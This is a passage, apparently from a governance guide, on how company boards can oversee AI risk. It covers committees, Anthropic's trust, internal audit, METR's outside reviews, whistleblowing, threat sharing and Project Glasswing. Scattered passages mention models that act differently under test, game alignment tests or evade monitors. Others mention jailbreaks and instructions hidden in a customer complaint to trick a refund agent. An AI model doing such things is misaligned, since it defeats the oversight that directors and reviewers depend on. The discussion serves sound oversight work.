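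Altman disputed her account. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that his removal followed a breakdown in trust and was not about product safety. It found that the old board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't tell who was right about each incident.

The ChatGPT launch shows why a company needs a written list of events to report to the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it used technology similar to that of models already available. An executive could in good faith have thought it too minor to mention. A rule requiring executives to tell the board about every public launch in advance would have removed the need for that judgement.

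A standing section of the report could have listed the safety reviews the company required for each new model, with the date and result of each. Directors could then have seen whether a review was missing, and a false entry would have been much easier to prove than a misleading remark in a meeting.

Better reports might not have saved the board's decision to remove Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but almost all the staff wanted him back, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them. However, the directors were asking employees to accept the loss of their chief executive without telling them what he had done. If the directors had first asked for specific information in writing and kept the answers, they would have had a record to show employees.

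## How a board checks what executives tell it

The people who report to a board on AI risk are usually the people whose work creates it, which weakens even a well-written report. A CTO who tells the board that a model passed its safety tests may also have chosen the tests. Directors can't easily check, since they don't see the logs and mostly wouldn't know how to read them. They need some sources of information that management does not control.

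A board can be misled even when executives are honest. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. A director reading the same report would probably not have noticed these problems.

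### Choosing a committee

The full board has the final say over a launch, but it may have only half an hour to discuss AI. A committee has more time. American stock exchanges require the members of an audit committee to be independent of management, and the committee already hears directly from auditors. However, its members tend to be finance specialists, and the company's accounts take up most of their meetings. A risk committee is better placed to compare an AI risk with the company's other risks. A technology committee may understand the systems best, but boards often create one to encourage investment, so it may share the CTO's enthusiasm.

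The bank could reasonably give AI to its risk committee and have the audit committee follow up on audit findings. A retailer with no risk committee can use its audit committee. A frontier developer needs a separate safety committee, because its worst risks would leave any other committee too little time for its other work. At least one member should be able to read a model's test results without help.

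The committee's powers matter more than its name. It should be able to meet the CISO and the head of internal audit without other executives present, hire its own experts at the company's expense, and make management wait for an answer. Otherwise it hears only a longer version of the presentation given to the full board. The bank's risk committee could, for example, pay an outside engineer to spend two days trying to trick the refund agent. This would cost little and give directors a result that no executive had seen first.

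### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company turned it into an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

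The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions on safety oversight when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under these conditions, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business, but he can attend that board's meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

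Much less is public about how the committee has used these powers. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News attributed the decision to the company as a whole, which leaves open whether the committee demanded it, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

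The committee's power to reject proposals may work even if nobody has seen it used, since executives may withdraw weak proposals first. The power may also be worthless. OpenAI could help outsiders judge, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee reviews each year and how many it delays or sends back. The committee still depends heavily on briefings from the leaders it supervises, so it also needs its own sources of information.

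### Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic has put some of the power to choose directors outside both management and the ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its share sale, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The filing divides votes among five classes of shares:

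| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
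| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Public shareholders would lose any ordinary vote against the founders, even if they all voted the same way. An investor with a tenth of the Class A votes would have about 5% of all votes.

The trust's shares give it no vote on whether to release a model, but it can remove the directors it elected if they keep approving releases it considers unsafe. That power is considerable as long as the trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors before the share sale, but one of those seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, who normally broke ties. If the two groups had disagreed about a release in early October, the chief executive could have decided it.

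Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs its board. Chairs usually have a large say in the agenda. A security chief in a dispute with management would therefore need another way to reach the directors, such as through a non-executive member of the board's safety and risk committee.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the trust offers the least protection when nearly everyone at the company wants to go ahead and only the trustees object.

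It is also unclear who could refuse a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do not always make the final decision. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. This exception is sensible, because a company can nearly always tell itself that a competitor would do the same. But someone has to decide when a case relies "heavily" on that argument, and management has an interest in the answer.

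No public dispute has tested these rules. Sharma thinks investors should ask what would happen if management, the board and the trust disagreed. Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust agreement themselves, since they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford a stake that large in a company of Anthropic's size.

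Sharma's most practical suggestion is for directors to ask the chief financial officer, before approving a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. The question applies to any developer. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the board has little practical power to order it.

### The case for internal audit

Committees and trustees still need someone to gather information for them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should use internal audit for this, as most large listed companies do. A chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, the board approves it, and the results usually go to the audit committee.

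Internal auditors would check whether the methods that the CTO's safety team uses to test models work, and would report their findings to the directors whether or not the CTO liked them. The safety team is not itself internal audit, even though its staff are independent-minded and work inside the company. Schuett expects internal auditors to find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate view of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed left out internal audit.

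Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. One found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. These results may not apply to frontier AI, and the links may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

Schuett also concedes that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture is the easiest of these to prevent. If the chief executive sets the auditors' pay, the auditors will learn which findings to soften, so the audit committee should hire the head of audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. Skill matters because an auditor who doesn't know that a model may behave differently when it detects a test could approve a test that measures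 very little.

A deployer's auditors have an easier job, but they need a large enough sample. Suppose the retailer's refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases. A random sample of 50 refunds has about a 60% chance of containing no violations. With 300 refunds, the chance falls to about 5%. Directors who hear that an audit found no problems should ask how many cases the auditors examined.

### Designing the audit

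Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare the options for what to audit, who should do it, how often and with what access. They reason from auditing standards and earlier research, not from trials at AI companies. They divide audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
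|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, the validity of tests, refusals and filters | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Protection of the weights, access, logs, monitoring, incident response | At a moderate pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, stop or override a release, and how warnings reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits examine the danger most directly, but they cannot show whether a thief could copy the weights. They also lose value as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues point out that many developers already have outsiders test their models, so these developers have much of what such an audit needs.

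A developer in that position should usually start by auditing its systems. A system audit could have found the internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests, and governance auditors could then have asked whose job it was to check for one. Auditing at all three levels costs the most, but the audits can share evidence and each may reveal failures that another misses.

The company must also choose between its own auditors and an outside firm. Internal auditors know the business, and using them exposes fewer secrets, but management can pressure them more easily. An outside firm is more independent, but the company must show it how the model weights are protected. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees. A small developer might then need only one permanent auditor.

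Annual audits are too slow for much of this work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three in a row. They recommend setting the schedule by subject. A developer might audit its governance once a year, access to its model weights every quarter, and its testing methods before each major release, with an extra audit after any serious incident. Software can check permissions continuously but can't judge whether a committee asked good questions.

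The hardest arguments are about auditors' access, because an auditor who can see everything is also a security risk. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (from interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results). An auditor limited to the first two learns only how the company is supposed to work.

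At the developer where 300 engineers could copy the weights, the written policy might well have allowed only 20 to do so. The auditor would need to see the access records, but not the weights, to discover the difference. For more sensitive material, the company can give auditors different levels of access, let them read it only in a secure room, or set their permissions to expire after a few days.

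### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that how much a board can learn from outsiders depends on the terms of the review. For a review published on October 20, 2026, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect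 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A board that heard only that METR agreed with management would miss the most important finding, the reason the risk is low. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe. Directors need to know what keeps the risk low now and what will keep it low in a year.

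METR had much more access for its next reviews, published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so a board would want to hear about this disagreement straight away.

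According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which important findings depended on redacted material. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had found that redactions mattered little to its conclusions except where noted. Reviewers with deeper access may learn more confidential information and so have to leave more out of their public reports.

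Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so Anthropic's board could read METR's evidence in full, rather than just the public version, and question METR's staff without executives present.

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while criticising its evidence. For example, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. This could mean that the risk was low, or that reviewers are reluctant to contradict a company's main conclusion without strong proof. Either way, directors will learn more from METR's criticisms than from its overall conclusion.

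### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

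Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

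Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, so he may have underestimated METR's willingness to criticise. But he is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

This weakness matters less if the evaluators report to the board, which already has the power to stop a release. They mainly need a direct route to the directors and protection from the executives they criticise. A board committee should therefore sign the evaluators' contract, and management should need the committee's consent to end the contract or restrict the evaluators' access.

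Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing works best when a company makes clear claims that someone can prove or disprove, and that AI developers rarely make such claims about safety. An auditor can confirm that 20 engineers have access to a model's weights, for example, but nobody can yet confirm in the same way that the model is safe, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned to game them during training.

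Boards can ask management for claims that are easier to check. For example, a reviewer could repeat the test behind "Our monitor caught 46 of 50 attempts by a model that we told to evade it," but "Our monitoring is strong" is too vague to test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Letting staff go around an executive

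A junior engineer is often the first to know about a skipped safety check. California requires large frontier developers to give some employees an anonymous reporting channel, but any company can set one up. The main requirement is that no report goes to the executive it concerns or to anyone who works for that executive.

A member of the security team at the developer with 300 engineers might want to report that the CTO had put off the repair. They could go to the head of internal audit, as Schuett suggests. A report about the chief executive should go straight to a non-executive director.

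Removing a name does not always make a report anonymous. If only three people knew about a delayed repair to the controls on access to a model's weights, the CTO could easily guess who had complained. An auditor can protect that person by including access to the weights in a routine audit of several systems and finding the problem there.

Employees also need to know that they may contact directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI dismissed him that April over an alleged leak. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, while the company said his concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell who was right. A written rule that staff may always take safety concerns to the board would have made a warning like the one he described a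 clear breach of company policy.

A rise in internal reports may be a good sign, though directors may see it as bad news. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American public companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer major lawsuits and smaller fines. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that companies do better when someone who can fix problems hears about them early.

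The committee should see how many reports were made, what they were about, how long each investigation took and what changed as a result. It should also check whether the people who made the reports still work at the company a year later, without revealing their names to management. A committee member could also interview safety and security staff who resign, since they risk less by being frank.

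### Questions for directors

Directors should ask for records that already exist, because a memo that an executive writes to answer their question mostly shows what that executive wants them to believe.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has checked this system besides the team that built it? | The reviewer's own report, with its dates, scope and limits | Management's summary of the report |
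| When did this committee last delay or change a launch? | Minutes that give the reason, and a record of what changed before the launch | "We have always agreed with management" |
| Can we afford to stop for 90 days? | The finance chief's estimate of the effect on cash, contracts and bonuses | "It won't come to that" |
| Is the risk low because the model is weak or because the safeguards are strong? | Separate test results for each, and a forecast for the next model | A single rating of "low" |
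| What did outside reviewers dispute, and what could they not see? | The unredacted review, a list of anything withheld, and a private meeting with the reviewers | The reviewers' overall conclusion |
| Who can dismiss the head of audit or send the evaluators away? | The committee's charter and the signed contracts | "Nobody would do that" |
| Which audit findings are overdue? | A list with owners, original deadlines and the number of extensions | The percentage that management has closed |
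| What happens if someone reports the chief executive? | The written procedure, and the result of a test report sent through the channel | A poster with a telephone number |

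## Working with other companies and with policymakers

A company can't deal with every AI risk on its own, even if its board is well informed. A criminal blocked by one developer can try the same trick on another's model, and a bank can't repair software it buys from a supplier. Executives therefore exchange warnings with competitors, press suppliers for better security, and advise or lobby governments. This work can make everyone safer, but it also gives companies a chance to weaken the rules they will have to follow.

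### Sharing threats with competitors

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on the safety and security of the most capable models. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes related to safety and security, such as testing models and improving safeguards.

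Suppose one developer's CISO learns that a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) can make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The CISO can send the prompt in confidence to the other five companies, which can each test it on their own models and fix any that answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that this helped them improve their systems. It doesn't give the number of warnings or repairs, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information. The information-sharing agreement doesn't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, though the forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

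Sharing information with competitors does not replace reporting to a government. The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but the forum's members would have to file those reports, so they benefit from narrow duties. A near miss may be something to share only with other companies, but a developer must report an incident to California when the state requires it, even if others already know about it.

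Companies that only use AI have other options. The Coalition for Secure AI, which began in 2024 and includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, publishes free guidance and tools for securing AI systems. The Agentic AI Foundation develops open standards for agents. It had 305 members by October 2026, including the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Most large industries have an information-sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, that circulates warnings about current attacks. If fraudsters trick the bank's refund agent with instructions hidden in a complaint, the bank can send its ISAC the wording and the pattern of payments, without customers' names. The centre passes them on with a colour label showing how widely recipients may share them. Another bank could test its own agent against the same wording that afternoon. This works only if members contribute warnings as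 well as read them, so a CISO should decide in advance who may send one without waiting for lawyers.

### Putting pressure on suppliers

A customer that can't inspect its suppliers' software can still threaten to stop buying it, as JPMorganChase's CISO did publicly in April 2025 in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). Opet complained that competition pushes software companies to release features before securing them. Because many firms depend on the same few providers, a break-in at one provider can spread to all its customers. Several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had cut some of them off from its systems.

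Opet's main technical objection was to the way online services connect to their customers' systems. Companies used to keep outside services separate from their internal systems, but many services now connect directly using *tokens*, digital keys that let a program in without a password. He gave the example of an AI calendar assistant with permission to read a company's email. A thief who broke into the assistant's supplier could read the email too. Opet wanted secure default settings and continuous evidence that controls work, instead of annual compliance checks, and he urged other customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something better.

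The letter was one of the most talked-about moments at that year's RSA Conference, a large security event, according to SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, but that attention doesn't show that suppliers changed their products. A CISO copying the idea should probably be more specific than Opet was, for example by announcing that from next January the company won't renew contracts with suppliers whose tokens last longer than an hour. Only a large customer can make such a threat credible, but small customers also benefit if the supplier changes the product for everyone.

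Companies can issue a joint statement more easily than they can act on it. In August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, OpenAI and more than 130 companies called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. A hospital or power company that signs should ask for help it can use at any hour, such as the phone number of an engineer at each developer who can cut off a model that is attacking it.

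### Project Glasswing

In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's maintainers, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. The delay avoids helping attackers before the flaw is fixed, and the prospect of publication puts pressure on maintainers to fix it.

AI has strained this arrangement by finding flaws faster than people can check them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 by June. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

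Anthropic (2026) describes on its public dashboard how it reports software flaws to maintainers. After a model identifies a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this check, including to those who ask for every finding.

The security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger and got a much less flattering result than the dashboard's:

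| On November 2, 2026 | Anthropic's dashboard | VulnCheck's count of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 7,349 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 (94.2%) were real | Not counted |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 5,083 (4,866 still open and 217 fixed) |
| Fixed | 629 | 217 |
| Duplicates and withdrawn findings | Not shown | 2,073 |

The two sources almost agree on how many flaws Anthropic reported, but they differ on how many have been fixed. The lower count of fixes, from the ledger, is probably too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself traces 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the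 ledger showed 202. Since then, the dashboard has added 208 fixes and the ledger only 15, which suggests that Anthropic isn't keeping the ledger up to date.

Even by the higher figure, maintainers have fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them. This is partly because more than half of the reports are recent, having entered the ledger after early September. But at the recent pace of about 100 fixes a month, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years.

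Many of those reports may not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). His results don't contradict the 94.2%, which is the outside firms' judgement of the findings they reviewed, but do show why maintainers' opinions matter more. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

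The ledger also leaves out what may be the programme's largest benefit. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in the ledger. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Nobody outside these companies can check how many of those patches came from Glasswing.

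Human review is the slowest step in handling reports of software flaws. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work to maintainers, who often aren't paid for it. A company that relies on an open-source project could lend the maintainers an engineer for a month, which would probably help more than another hundred flaw reports.

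### Shorter deadlines

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw it reports and 45 days to fix any other, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the 90-day period assumed nobody else would soon find the same flaw, and that AI has made this assumption false. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which gives the argument some support, although Anthropic's own models may have found some of these flaws twice.

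The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic will agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Some maintainers will still miss their deadlines, and attackers will then be able to read about flaws that have no fix.

Deployers will also have less time to install fixes, because Anthropic will publish full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a fix becomes available, down from 45. A bank that installs updates once a quarter could therefore run the flawed version for two months after attackers can read those details. Its CISO should find out before January which systems can't be updated within 30 days.

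### The PHP emergency

During audits with OpenAI and Google models, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They reported the flaws privately, but word got out in October 2026 before a fix was ready. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026).

News of the PHP2Shell flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would find the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of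 mass attacks.

Nobody can know whether the closures prevented something worse, but a break-in would have done far more harm than the closures did. Most companies will not be in the small group told about such a flaw in confidence, and will learn of it from rumours. The CISO needs authority to take parts of a website offline in response to a credible rumour, and a list of which pages can be closed first. A retailer might close old marketing sites that nobody has updated for years and keep its order page open behind extra filters.

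### Advice, evidence and tests for governments

Companies can influence policy by commenting on draft standards, which NIST and other agencies publish for a fixed comment period and then revise. A useful comment identifies a sentence, explains what would go wrong in practice and offers a replacement. A long letter praising innovation doesn't help officials revise the draft. The retailer's CISO could point out, for instance, that the US agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out a refund agent that obeys instructions hidden in a complaint. An official can use that comment even if the retailer is tiny.

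In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told a House subcommittee in June that AI's hacking abilities had followed a predictable trend and should not have surprised anyone. He said he would not advocate specific policies because the forum has a rule against lobbying, but he asked for clearer guidance on competition law and advised against building new information-sharing channels from scratch. Both suggestions are reasonable and would suit the forum's members. Legislators should treat expert testimony from an industry body as evidence from an interested party, even when the witness is careful.

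Governments can also test models before release. Meserole describes voluntary arrangements between many developers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found that a version of GPT-5.5 could complete a complex simulated attack. Government testers may know about threats too secret to share with a company. For the test to matter, the CTO has to give the testers the model early enough for a bad result to delay the launch. The company should also agree in writing on who receives the result.

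### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists try to change particular laws, usually in private meetings. Every quarter, American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but not what their lobbyists said.

Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched one called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws, and an early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

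Both sides can argue that they are defending the public interest. But a legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising over one bill may decide not to write the next one, even if the advertising changes no votes on the merits. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, which is a legal difference, though voters and legislators may not care much about it.

### Sam Altman at the Security Council

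On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for common testing standards, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments and technical experts. He also said companies should not train models without a strong case that people will stay in control of them. The day before, OpenAI had asked the United States to lead work on global standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

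The speech drew attention but not the support of the United States, the government that mattered most. President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Within days, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, a decision consistent with Altman's promise to slow down when necessary.

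Others can hold the company to what its chief executive says in such a speech. Taken literally, zero tolerance for catastrophic risk would rule out training any frontier model, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. Altman also told the Council that a competitive race is no reason for rash decisions, but OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. Before a speech like this, the CTO and the CISO should compare the draft with the company's written policies and change one or the other if they conflict.

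In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, and promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also face serious consequences for holding to a position. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to keep a supplier out of its contracts.

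In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

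That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Most developers keep some control over their models after selling access because they need it to repair flaws and stop misuse, and a government could describe that control as a danger. A developer that wants to restrict military uses should therefore settle the restrictions before signing a contract, and tell the board what it would cost to lose every customer that works for the Pentagon. Deployers have a simpler problem. A defence contractor that built its systems around Claude needs a second supplier, regardless of which side it thinks is right.

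### Who benefits from the rules

Critics of this cooperation worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry. Large AI companies can benefit even from rules that apply to every developer. If all developers had to buy a $5 million audit, it would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.01% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million in revenue 10%.

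Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they first wanted federal oversight and have reportedly modelled the new body on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

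FINRA has force because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. A body that three competitors create and can leave would have neither advantage. It could still be useful, because these companies know more than most governments about testing frontier models, and a shared test would make their results easier to compare. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not entrench established companies. The three companies could show their commitment to this by giving outsiders most of the votes, publishing every draft and charging small developers less.

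### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even when they have good reasons. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, and refused to consider the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. If the CTOs of two developers privately agreed that neither would release a model before March, they could be in serious trouble, no matter how dangerous the models were.

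Each developer can still decide on its own to wait, and can say so publicly. Sharing a jailbreak or the address of an attacker's server carries much less antitrust risk than sharing release dates or prices. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause competition problems. Congress added a specific exemption the following year. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025 and was then renewed only temporarily, so lawyers need to check that it is in force.

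Pressure on suppliers raises the same issue. Opet could announce what JPMorganChase would do and invite others to follow. If ten banks met and agreed to boycott a supplier, the legal risk would be much greater. The safest route to a joint slowdown by developers is a law or government order that applies to all of them.

### Sharing without giving away secrets

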